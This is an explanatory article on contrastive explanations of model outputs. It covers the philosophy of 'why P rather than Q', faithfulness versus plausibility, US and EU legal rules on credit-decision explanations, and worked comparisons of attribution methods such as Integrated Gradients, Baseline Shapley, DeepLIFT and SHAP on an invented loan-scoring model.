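# Explaining AI outputs by comparison: baselines, counterfactuals and what auditors can verify

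## Explaining an output by comparing it with an alternative

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" For example, an applicant might ask why a bank's model declined a loan rather than approving it, or a user might ask why an image classifier labelled a photograph a crow rather than a magpie. A good answer states what separates the actual outcome from the alternative. Philosophers worked out much of the logic of such questions in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable, adopted this logic, and many of their methods depend on such comparisons.

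Here, a model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. The input consists of features, which are separate pieces of information such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word. The output may be a score, a category, a decision or the next word of a text. The provider runs the model and issues explanations of it, and the auditor checks those explanations. Many auditors have only query access, which means they can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's code or parameters.

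### Why P rather than Q?

Every event has many causes, and different people want to know about different ones. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton observes that a peasant may attribute a famine in India to drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to stock food. They can both be right because they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why the famine happened in India rather than in another country where the rains also failed. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact (P) and the alternative the foil (Q).

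Under Lipton's difference condition, quoted in *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018), an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a partial paralysis that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, provided that Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis still caused the paresis but does not explain the difference between them.

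David Lewis had proposed a slightly different test, in which the explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. By this test, Monash University's invitation explains why Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. Lipton's condition rules it out in that case, because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart. A lender can make the same mistake by telling a declined applicant that a short credit record counted against them, when approved applicants had records just as short.

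Naming a foil also makes the question answerable. Someone who asks only "why P?" is asking what would have been different earlier if P had not happened, and there may be countless ways for P not to happen. A foil picks out one of them and holds fixed everything the two cases share, including things the questioner does not know about. Lipton imagines a car belching black smoke. A complete list of the causes would be little help to its owner, because many of them also keep the engine running. The owner would do better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

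Lipton's condition doesn't say what makes one event the counterpart of another, or what to do when fact and foil differ in several ways at once, some with opposing effects. The second problem is normal when explaining a model, since two loan applicants may differ in dozens of features. *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, by Shan, recounts a dispute among philosophers over whether all scientific explanation is contrastive, none of it is, or the disagreement is only about words, but a method that works by comparison needs a contrast whichever view is right.

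Miller formalized the difference condition using structural causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that fix the value of each from the values of others. The definition starts from an actual cause, a smallest set of true variable values such that the event would not have occurred if those variables had taken certain other values. A contrastive cause is a pair of assignments of values to the same variables. The first is part of an actual cause of P. The second would be part of a cause of Q in some situation that the model allows, though Q must in fact be false. The two assignments must differ on every variable, which is Lipton's condition, and the pair must be as large as these rules permit, so that it omits no relevant difference.

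Miller's example is a program that sorts arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why it labelled an image a bee rather than a fly, one should say that the animal has a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly would have no stinger and two wings. Having six legs is also an actual cause of the label "bee", but the explanation omits it because flies have six legs too. Miller's equations describe the program, which is what an auditor examines, so a stinger counts as a cause of the output "bee" even though it doesn't make an animal a bee. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, have since recast the question "why P rather than Q?" in propositional logic, computing causes for both P and Q and comparing them.

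### What can serve as the contrast

The contrast is whatever alternative an explanation sets the output against, and methods differ mainly in where they get it.

The alternative can be another input. Attribution methods compare the output with the output at a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs, and divide the difference among the features. Other methods use a counterfactual, a changed input that is usually close to the original, to find out how the model would have answered. Some of them search for a small change that alters the decision. A counterfactual is easy to confuse with a foil, which is an output that the model did not give rather than a changed input.

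The alternative can be another output for the same input. Miller points out that a crow's beak and feathers are good evidence for "crow" but don't explain "crow rather than magpie", because magpies have them too. The relevant difference is the magpie's white colouring. The same approach suits a language model, which assigns a score to every word it might produce next.

The alternative can be another internal state. In activation patching, a researcher copies part of a model's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another and observes the effect on the output.

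Finally, the alternative can be another version of the model. In *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach*, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) propose that when further training changes a model's behaviour, an explanation should address the difference between the old and new versions. In a small experiment, they studied a language model that gave harmful medical advice as a result of fine-tuning. When they replaced the state of one late layer with the original model's, the fine-tuned model's answers moved closer to the original's.

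People seldom state the foil they have in mind. The bank robber Willie Sutton, when asked why he robbed banks, supposedly replied that that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wondered why he robbed anything at all. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how listeners infer the foil. They gave 15 short scenes to 200 people in four groups. One group chose the foil that a questioner probably meant. The other groups judged what would happen next, which alternative was closest to what did happen, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead predicted the choice of foil best, accounting for 67% of its variance, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for expectations of what would happen next. A provider who takes the nearest alternative as the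 foil may therefore answer a different question from the one the person meant. A language model can't be trusted to guess the foil either, since GPT-5.2 agreed with the most common human choice in 10 of the 15 scenes.

### Convincing people and matching the model

An explanation can answer the question asked and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

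Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed it. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were always wrong about what had influenced the model's output.

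*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) reports a study of how people rate explanations drawn from the system's own decision structure. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent is a program that acts on explicit beliefs and goals, which its designers arrange in a tree of goals and the plans for reaching them. Software can use the tree to explain an action by listing the goals the agent was pursuing, the conditions that held and the options it ranked lower. For a contrastive question, which asks why the agent took one action rather than another, the software omits every factor that doesn't affect that choice. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee. The full explanation has six factors, but the answer to "why your own card rather than a colleague's?" has two: its own card was available, and it preferred using that one.

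Winikoff recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three episodes about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and rated their trust in each system. At the end, they all compared the full and contrastive versions side by side. Of 161 responses, 104 passed checks for attention and consistency.

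Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two pancake episodes, and the full explanation in the third pancake episode and one drone episode. They showed no significant preference in the other two drone episodes. In the third pancake episode, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", while the full one also mentioned that the first side was ready. The software had compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake in the air, and Winikoff suggests that readers who had never considered tossing it found the answer irrelevant.

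Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But the medians with no explanation were 3.33 and 3.5, and trust with either kind of explanation did not differ significantly from trust with none. In two episodes, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given no explanation.

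Both kinds of explanation came from the same tree, although Winikoff put them into English by hand. The difference in ratings was therefore not due to a difference in source. Participants never saw the tree, so they could not have checked the explanations against it. The groups were small, about 35 people each. Both systems were simple inventions that behaved sensibly, so the study cannot show whether explanations help people withdraw trust from a system that does not deserve it.

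In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 participants the output of a model that ignored grades and class rank and predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. One group saw a candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on the model's origins. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The added material was accurate but did not reveal how the model produced its predictions. The third group followed the model in 82.6% of cases, against 69.5% for the other two, and trusted it more than the first group did. No participant fully worked out what the model was using. Its advertised accuracy of 93.7% was lower than the 94.8% one would get by predicting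 that every candidate passes.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that two training methods improved the plausibility of models' explanations more consistently than their fidelity, or how well they captured the models' current decision process. A third method made models less vulnerable to misleading shortcuts in the data but lowered their explanations' fidelity score.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict with degrees of faithfulness, since an explanation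 simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere. An auditor therefore learns little from a claim that an explanation is faithful unless the provider also states which test it passed and on what inputs.

### The claims an auditor may have to check

How an auditor can check an explanation depends on what the provider claims. If the claim is that a certain change to the input would alter the decision, an auditor can check it by submitting the changed input to the same model, given the access to do so. A claim that certain features contributed certain amounts has no definite meaning until the provider states the baseline and the rule for dividing the difference among the features. A provider may also claim that a feature, such as the applicant's sex, had no effect. If that means no effect on any decision, a single pair of inputs that differ only in sex can refute it, but however many pairs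 the auditor tests without finding a difference, the claim may still fail on untested inputs. To check a claim that a particular internal component produced the output, the auditor needs to see or alter the inside of the model.

All of these are easier to examine on a model small enough to work out by hand. Take an invented loan model with three features: *a* is the applicant's income band, *b* is the number of years of clean credit record, and *g* is 1 if the applicant belongs to a legally protected group and 0 otherwise. The model computes

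score = a × b² + 4g

and approval needs a score of at least 20. An applicant with a = 2, b = 3 and g = 0 scores 2 × 9 + 0 = 18, so the model declines the application. The fact is "declined" and the foil is "approved". With g = 1 and everything else unchanged, the score would be 22.

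## What the law asks an explanation to show

A lender in the United States that used this loan model to decline an application would have to tell the applicant why. In the European Union, the applicant could demand an explanation under data protection law and, eventually, under the AI Act. The US rules suggest comparing the applicant with other applicants. The EU's highest court has suggested considering how the result would have changed if the applicant's data had been different, while the AI Act doesn't specify a comparison.

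### Reasons for a credit denial in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. A lender that declines an application must give the applicant its principal reasons, or notice of the right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, also publishes an official interpretation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors in that system, and may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, because its link to creditworthiness is unclear.

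This requires faithfulness only in a narrow sense, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The applicant then has to guess what was wrong with their length of residence and how much longer would have been enough. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

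The lender still has to pick the principal reasons, and the interpretation describes two ways to do so by comparison. The lender may identify the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or it may use the average for all applicants instead. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

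The choice of comparison group can change the reasons a lender gives. Suppose a lender awards applicants points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 100. An applicant scores 85, and the lender plans to give two reasons for the denial.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 12 | 24 | 4 |
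| Length of credit record | 25 | 29 | 4 | 37 | 12 |
| Existing debt | 22 | 25 | 3 | 31 | 9 |
| Length of residence | 18 | 16 | −2 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 85 | 102 | 17 | 112 | 27 |

The applicant fell short of people who only just passed mainly on income, and then on length of credit record. When the comparison is with all applicants, the two largest shortfalls were in credit record and existing debt, with income third. The lender could send either pair of reasons. If it gave three reasons, both lists would have the same factors in a different order, so the choice of group matters most here when the lender gives few reasons.

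The applicant can't learn from either list how to get approved. Raising the income score to the average of those who just passed would add 12 points, for a total of 97. Raising the credit-record score to the average of all applicants would also bring the total to 97.

An auditor with the scorecard, the averages and the lender's choice of group could recompute the reasons exactly. The applicant could not, because the interpretation does not require the lender to disclose any of these. The lender may calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it, so the auditor would also need to know when the lender calculated them.

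The method is simple to apply here because the scorecard adds up a separate score for each factor. The applicant's shortfalls from the group's average scores therefore add up to the gap between the applicant's total and the group's average total. The loan model multiplies income by the square of the credit record, so neither factor has its own score to compare with an average. The lender would first need a rule for dividing the product between them.

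The CFPB has addressed complex models in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In the second, the CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders using such models could rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons did not accurately identify the real ones. The CFPB said that year that lenders had to give specific reasons even if a black-box model made them hard to identify, and that ticking boxes was not enough if it left the applicant misinformed.

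The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. But the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes that this mass withdrawal of guidance left the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation unchanged, and did not criticize any particular document (NCLC, 2025). A lender with a complex model must therefore still accurately describe the factors it scored. Lenders and courts no longer have the agency's explicit guidance that difficulty is no excuse, although a court may still find the reasoning persuasive. The CFPB also announced that it would largely leave enforcement to others, which makes other agencies and consumers' lawsuits more important as checks.

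The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the April 2026 rule mainly removed liability for disparate impact (the harm that a neutral-looking practice does to a protected group), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. An auditor can therefore no longer show a breach of Regulation B just by showing that a factor has a disparate impact. None of these changes concerns the reasons for a denial. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations challenged the rollback in federal court in October.

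### A refused phone contract in Austria

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it.

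The company gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. There were strong signs that even this information was wrong, because it suggested that CK had very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had led to her being refused. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already disclosed enough. CK then took the matter to the Vienna Administrative Court.

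That court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the company should disclose. The list covered CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data would receive the same value. The expert also included scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the disclosed information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the GDPR required enough information for such a check.

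In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to enable her to understand the decision well enough to contest it. The company could not simply hand over an algorithm or describe every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining. If the actual assessment differed from the result it had given CK, the company had to explain the difference.

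The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court offered it as one possibility rather than a rule. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, and its answer does not require an explanation full enough for CK to verify by herself.

Such an explanation can omit relevant factors, as the loan model shows. The declined applicant would have been approved with an income one band higher (a score of 27), one more year of clean credit record (32), or membership of the protected group (22). If the lender reported only the income change, its answer would be true and intelligible, but the applicant would not learn that group membership affects the decision. The judgment contains no rule for choosing which variations to report.

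Trade secrets can limit what CK receives but cannot justify refusing her everything. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case and decides how much to pass on. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. As a result, an authority or court may be able to compare the explanation with the real calculation when the person affected cannot, unless the company has a technical way to prove the explanation without revealing the secret.

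### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. Article 86, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The person must also believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all the systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness.

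Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The Court of Justice has found that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 will probably matter most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help.

Annex IV lists what a system's developer (the "provider" in the Act) must document. Point 2(b) covers the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. Point 2(e) covers an assessment of the human oversight the system needs, including technical measures to help deployers interpret its outputs. Measuring a parameter's relevance requires a comparison, such as running the system with a different value, but neither point specifies which comparison to use.

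This documentation is for regulators and notified bodies, which are independent organisations that assess some systems before sale. Article 86 gives the affected person no right to it. A notified body can also obtain access to a trained model and its parameters, but only where necessary and after other reasonable means have failed. Few Annex III systems will undergo such an assessment, however. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the types of system that notified bodies may cover, and the only Annex III systems on that list are biometric. The developer of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance. A credit applicant who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation through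 that authority if they need it for their work.

The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also moved most duties for the stand-alone systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers the documentation duty but not Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

An applicant declined today probably can't rely on Article 86. It concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, does not take effect until December 2027. Article 111(2) also exempts deployers and developers of high-risk systems that were on the market before that date, unless the design changes significantly from then on. Every credit-scoring system now in use falls into that group.

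The exemption in Article 111(2) appears to include Article 86, because it is worded to cover the whole Act apart from its outright prohibitions. On that reading, a lender could keep an older system after December 2027 and owe no explanation under the Act as long as the design stayed essentially the same. For systems intended for public authorities, the Act sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030. One could argue that the exemption does not reach Article 86, since Annex III already exists as a list and the recital explaining the exemption discusses developers' obligations, not the rights of people affected.

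### No prescribed method, baseline or distance

Under any of these rules, two honest lenders could explain the same decision by the same model differently. The CFPB expressly leaves the method open, and the choice between its two suggested comparison groups, which serve as baselines, can change an attribution. The Court of Justice allows an explanation by variation but doesn't define how to measure the size of a change. A lender that claims to report the smallest change must therefore decide whether one income band is a smaller change than one year of clean credit record. Article 86 and the two points of Annex IV prescribe neither a method nor a baseline.

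The US and GDPR rules require the explanation to concern the factors or procedure actually used, but an auditor can't fully test that without knowing how the lender produced the explanation. The auditor needs the full explanation specification: the model, the method, the baseline or distance measure, the settings, any random seed and the rule for choosing among results. For the scorecard, this would include the comparison group, the date of the averages and the number of reasons. None of these rules expressly entitles the applicant to the full specification, but the GDPR lets a European data protection authority demand all the information it needs for its work.

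## Dividing the difference from a baseline among the inputs

Attribution methods take a model f, an input x and a baseline x′, and divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features. In the loan model, they divide the product a × b² between income and credit record.

The loan examples here use the baseline (0, 0, 0), which stands for an applicant who has an income band of 0, has no clean credit record and is outside the protected group. The model gives this baseline a score of 0 and gives the declined applicant, (2, 3, 0), a score of 18, so there are 18 points to divide. The attributions explain why the applicant scored 18 rather than 0. Explaining why the model declined the applicant rather than approving them would require a different baseline.

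### Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley

A model's gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. A simple approach is to multiply each feature's value by the gradient at the input. At the declined applicant's values, the score rises at a rate of b² = 9 points per income band and 2ab = 12 points per year of credit record. Multiplying these rates by the applicant's values gives 18 for income and 36 for credit record. These add up to 54, three times the actual score, because the rates are higher at the applicant's values than anywhere between them and the baseline.

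A gradient can also understate an input's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the whole output.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

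IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the declined applicant, the point at α has a = 2α, b = 3α and g = 0. The slope there is b² = 9α² for income and 2ab = 12α² for credit record. The average of α² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the attributions are:

- income: 2 × 9 × 1/3 = 6
- credit record: 3 × 12 × 1/3 = 12
- group membership: 0 × 4 = 0

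The features' shares add up to 18 because, on any short stretch of the line from the baseline to the input, the change in score is the sum of each feature's slope times its change. Adding up the stretches gives the whole difference.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, analyse another method, which they call Baseline Shapley. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The calculation starts at the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in output when it switches. It then averages each feature's credit over all possible orders:

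BSᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The loan model's inputs can be taken in six orders, but the position of g makes no difference because g is 0 in both the baseline and the applicant.

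| Order | Income | Credit record | Group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before credit record (3 orders) | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Credit record before income (3 orders) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The feature that switches first adds nothing, because the product of the two is 0 while the other feature is still 0, so the feature that switches second gets all 18 points.

Both methods satisfy completeness, but this only requires the three attributions to add up to 18, which many sets of numbers do. The methods differ because they evaluate the model at different inputs. Baseline Shapley uses only inputs in which each feature has either its baseline value or its actual value. On those inputs the loan model's scores are 0, 0, 0 and 18. A model that computed 3ab would produce the same four scores, so Baseline Shapley would give it the same attributions, even though only the loan model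 squares the credit record. Integrated Gradients uses the model's slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and the squaring affects those slopes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that, from a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients divides any product of powers in proportion to the exponents. The exponents in a × b² are 1 and 2, so a gets 6 and b gets 12.

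Sundararajan and Najmi connect Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients by dividing each feature's change into m equal steps and applying the Shapley value to the steps. For the loan model, this attributes 6 + 3/m to income and 12 − 3/m to credit record. One step gives 9 and 9, the same as Baseline Shapley. Two steps give 7.5 and 10.5, and as m grows, the attributions approach the 6 and 12 given by Integrated Gradients.

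The two methods often agree. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that they give identical attributions for smooth models that add up a separate function of each feature, and for models that only multiply features together. If the loan model used a × b, both methods would attribute 3 points each to income and credit record. If it used a × b², a lender that had to name one principal reason for the score would name the credit record under Integrated Gradients, but income and credit record would tie under Baseline Shapley.

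Group membership gets an attribution of zero only because the applicant and the baseline have the same value of g. Both methods would give g an attribution of 4 for a member of the protected group, so an auditor would be wrong to take the zero as proof that the model ignores group membership.

### DeepLIFT and SHAP

DeepLIFT was designed for neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) run the network on the baseline and on the input, and record how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. They then work backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's difference among the neurons that feed into it.

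DeepLIFT tracks the shares with multipliers. The multiplier from x to t is the contribution of x to the change in t, divided by the change in x. It is like a slope measured over the whole distance from the baseline. To get the multiplier from an input to the output, DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each route through the network and adds the products. Under the Linear rule, used for weighted sums, each input's contribution is its weight times its change. Under the Rescale rule, used for functions of a single number, the multiplier is the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input.

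A network can compute the function that goes flat as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. As x goes from 0 to 2, 1 − x goes from 1 to −1, and its ReLU goes from 1 to 0. The three multipliers are −1, 1/2 and −1, and their product is 1/2. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives x an attribution of 1, whereas the gradient gave 0.

The Rescale rule can give no credit to an input whose effects cancel out. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two numbers as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). With inputs 3 and 1 and a zero baseline, the Rescale rule gives the whole output of 1 to the second input and nothing to the first. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative changes separately. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the rule as averaging the effect of the positive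 part before and after adding the negative part. In this example, RevealCancel gives each input 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives the same result as the Rescale rule here, and Baseline Shapley gives the same result as RevealCancel. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), replaces the single baseline with a distribution. In a common version, software draws baselines from a background dataset, such as a sample of past applicants, computes Baseline Shapley for each and averages the results. The attributions then add up to f(x) minus the average output over those baselines. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) describes the widely used program KernelSHAP and the earlier method quantitative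 input influence as averages of this kind over different distributions. The user no longer has to defend a single reference input, but the explanation specification must now include the dataset.

### The axioms

Researchers compare attribution methods by the general properties, or axioms, they satisfy. In the table, Aᵢ(f) is the attribution of feature i for model f, and z is any input.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
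|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attributions add up to the difference in output | Σ Aᵢ(f) = f(x) − f(x′) | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets 0 | If f(z) never changes with zᵢ, then Aᵢ(f) = 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions | Aᵢ(cf + dh) = cAᵢ(f) + dAᵢ(h) | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal attributions | If swapping zᵢ and zⱼ never changes f(z), xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(f) = Aⱼ(f) | Yes | Yes |
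| Implementation invariance | Models with the same output on every input get the same attributions | If f(z) = h(z) for all z, then Aᵢ(f) = Aᵢ(h) | Yes | Yes |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's unit or zero point changes no attribution | Replacing zⱼ with czⱼ + d (c ≠ 0) in x, x′ and f leaves every Aᵢ the same | Yes | Yes |
| Demand monotonicity | If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution | If f is non-decreasing in zᵢ, Aᵢ(f) is non-decreasing in xᵢ | No | Yes |
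| Proportionality | If only the sum of the features matters and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values | If f(z) = h(Σ zⱼ) and x′ = 0, then Aᵢ(f) = kxᵢ for some k | Yes | No |

Integrated Gradients fails demand monotonicity on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If the first number is 0.5 and the second is 1, the method attributes the whole output of 0.5 to the first. If the first number rises to 2, its attribution drops to 0, even though raising it can never lower the output. A lender might struggle to explain to a customer why income counted for less when it was higher.

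Baseline Shapley violates proportionality, as Sundararajan and Najmi show with the cube of a sum. For inputs of 5 and 1, the output is 216. Integrated Gradients attributes 180 and 36 to them, in the same 5 to 1 ratio, while Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46.

Baseline Shapley can also divide the same prediction differently depending on how the inputs are recorded. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, consider a model of default risk that uses income and two counts of late payments. A lender could count payments up to three months late and payments more than three months late, or it could count all late payments and those more than three months late. In their example, an applicant has 40 payments more than three months late and no other late payments. Baseline Shapley attributes about half of the predicted risk to late payments under the first method and about two-thirds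 under the second, though the facts and the predictions are the same. Integrated Gradients attributes 80% to them under both.

DeepLIFT satisfies completeness by construction, but it violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that produce the same output for all inputs. The first subtracts 1 from the first input before applying a ReLU, and the second subtracts 1 after applying it. For the inputs 3 and 1, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives attributions of 2 and −1 for the first network and 1.5 and −0.5 for the second. Subtracting the second network's output from the first's would give a network that always outputs 0, yet DeepLIFT would give its inputs attributions of 0.5 and −0.5. DeepLIFT can therefore also fail the dummy axiom, although Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it satisfies it.

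Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar objection to Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values layer by layer, and the loan model shows why. Suppose the program squares b and then multiplies the result by a. Splitting the product equally gives income and credit record 9 each. If the program instead multiplies a by b and then by b again, the final b gets 9, and a and b split the other 9 equally. Income then gets 4.5 and credit record 13.5. Both versions return the same outputs, so an auditor with only query access can't tell which one the provider runs.

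### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Providers sometimes justify an attribution method by saying that it is the only one that satisfies certain axioms. Lloyd Shapley proved the original result in 1953 for a function v that assigns a number to every set of players and 0 to the empty set. Exactly one way of dividing the full set's value among the players satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity.

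Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts by writing any v as a weighted sum of simple games. Each simple game has value 1 if all the members of a particular team are present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, the dummy axiom gives nothing to players outside the team, and symmetry and completeness give the members equal shares. Linearity then determines each player's share of v. The loan model's v is 18 times the simple game whose team is income and credit record, so income and credit record must each get 9.

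The axioms in this theorem are conditions on v, but the table states them as conditions on the model. Income and credit record are interchangeable in v, because v contains only the scores 0 and 18. They are not interchangeable in a × b², so symmetry as a condition on the model does not require equal shares. When features can take any value on a continuous scale, infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms, so further conditions are needed to single out one method.

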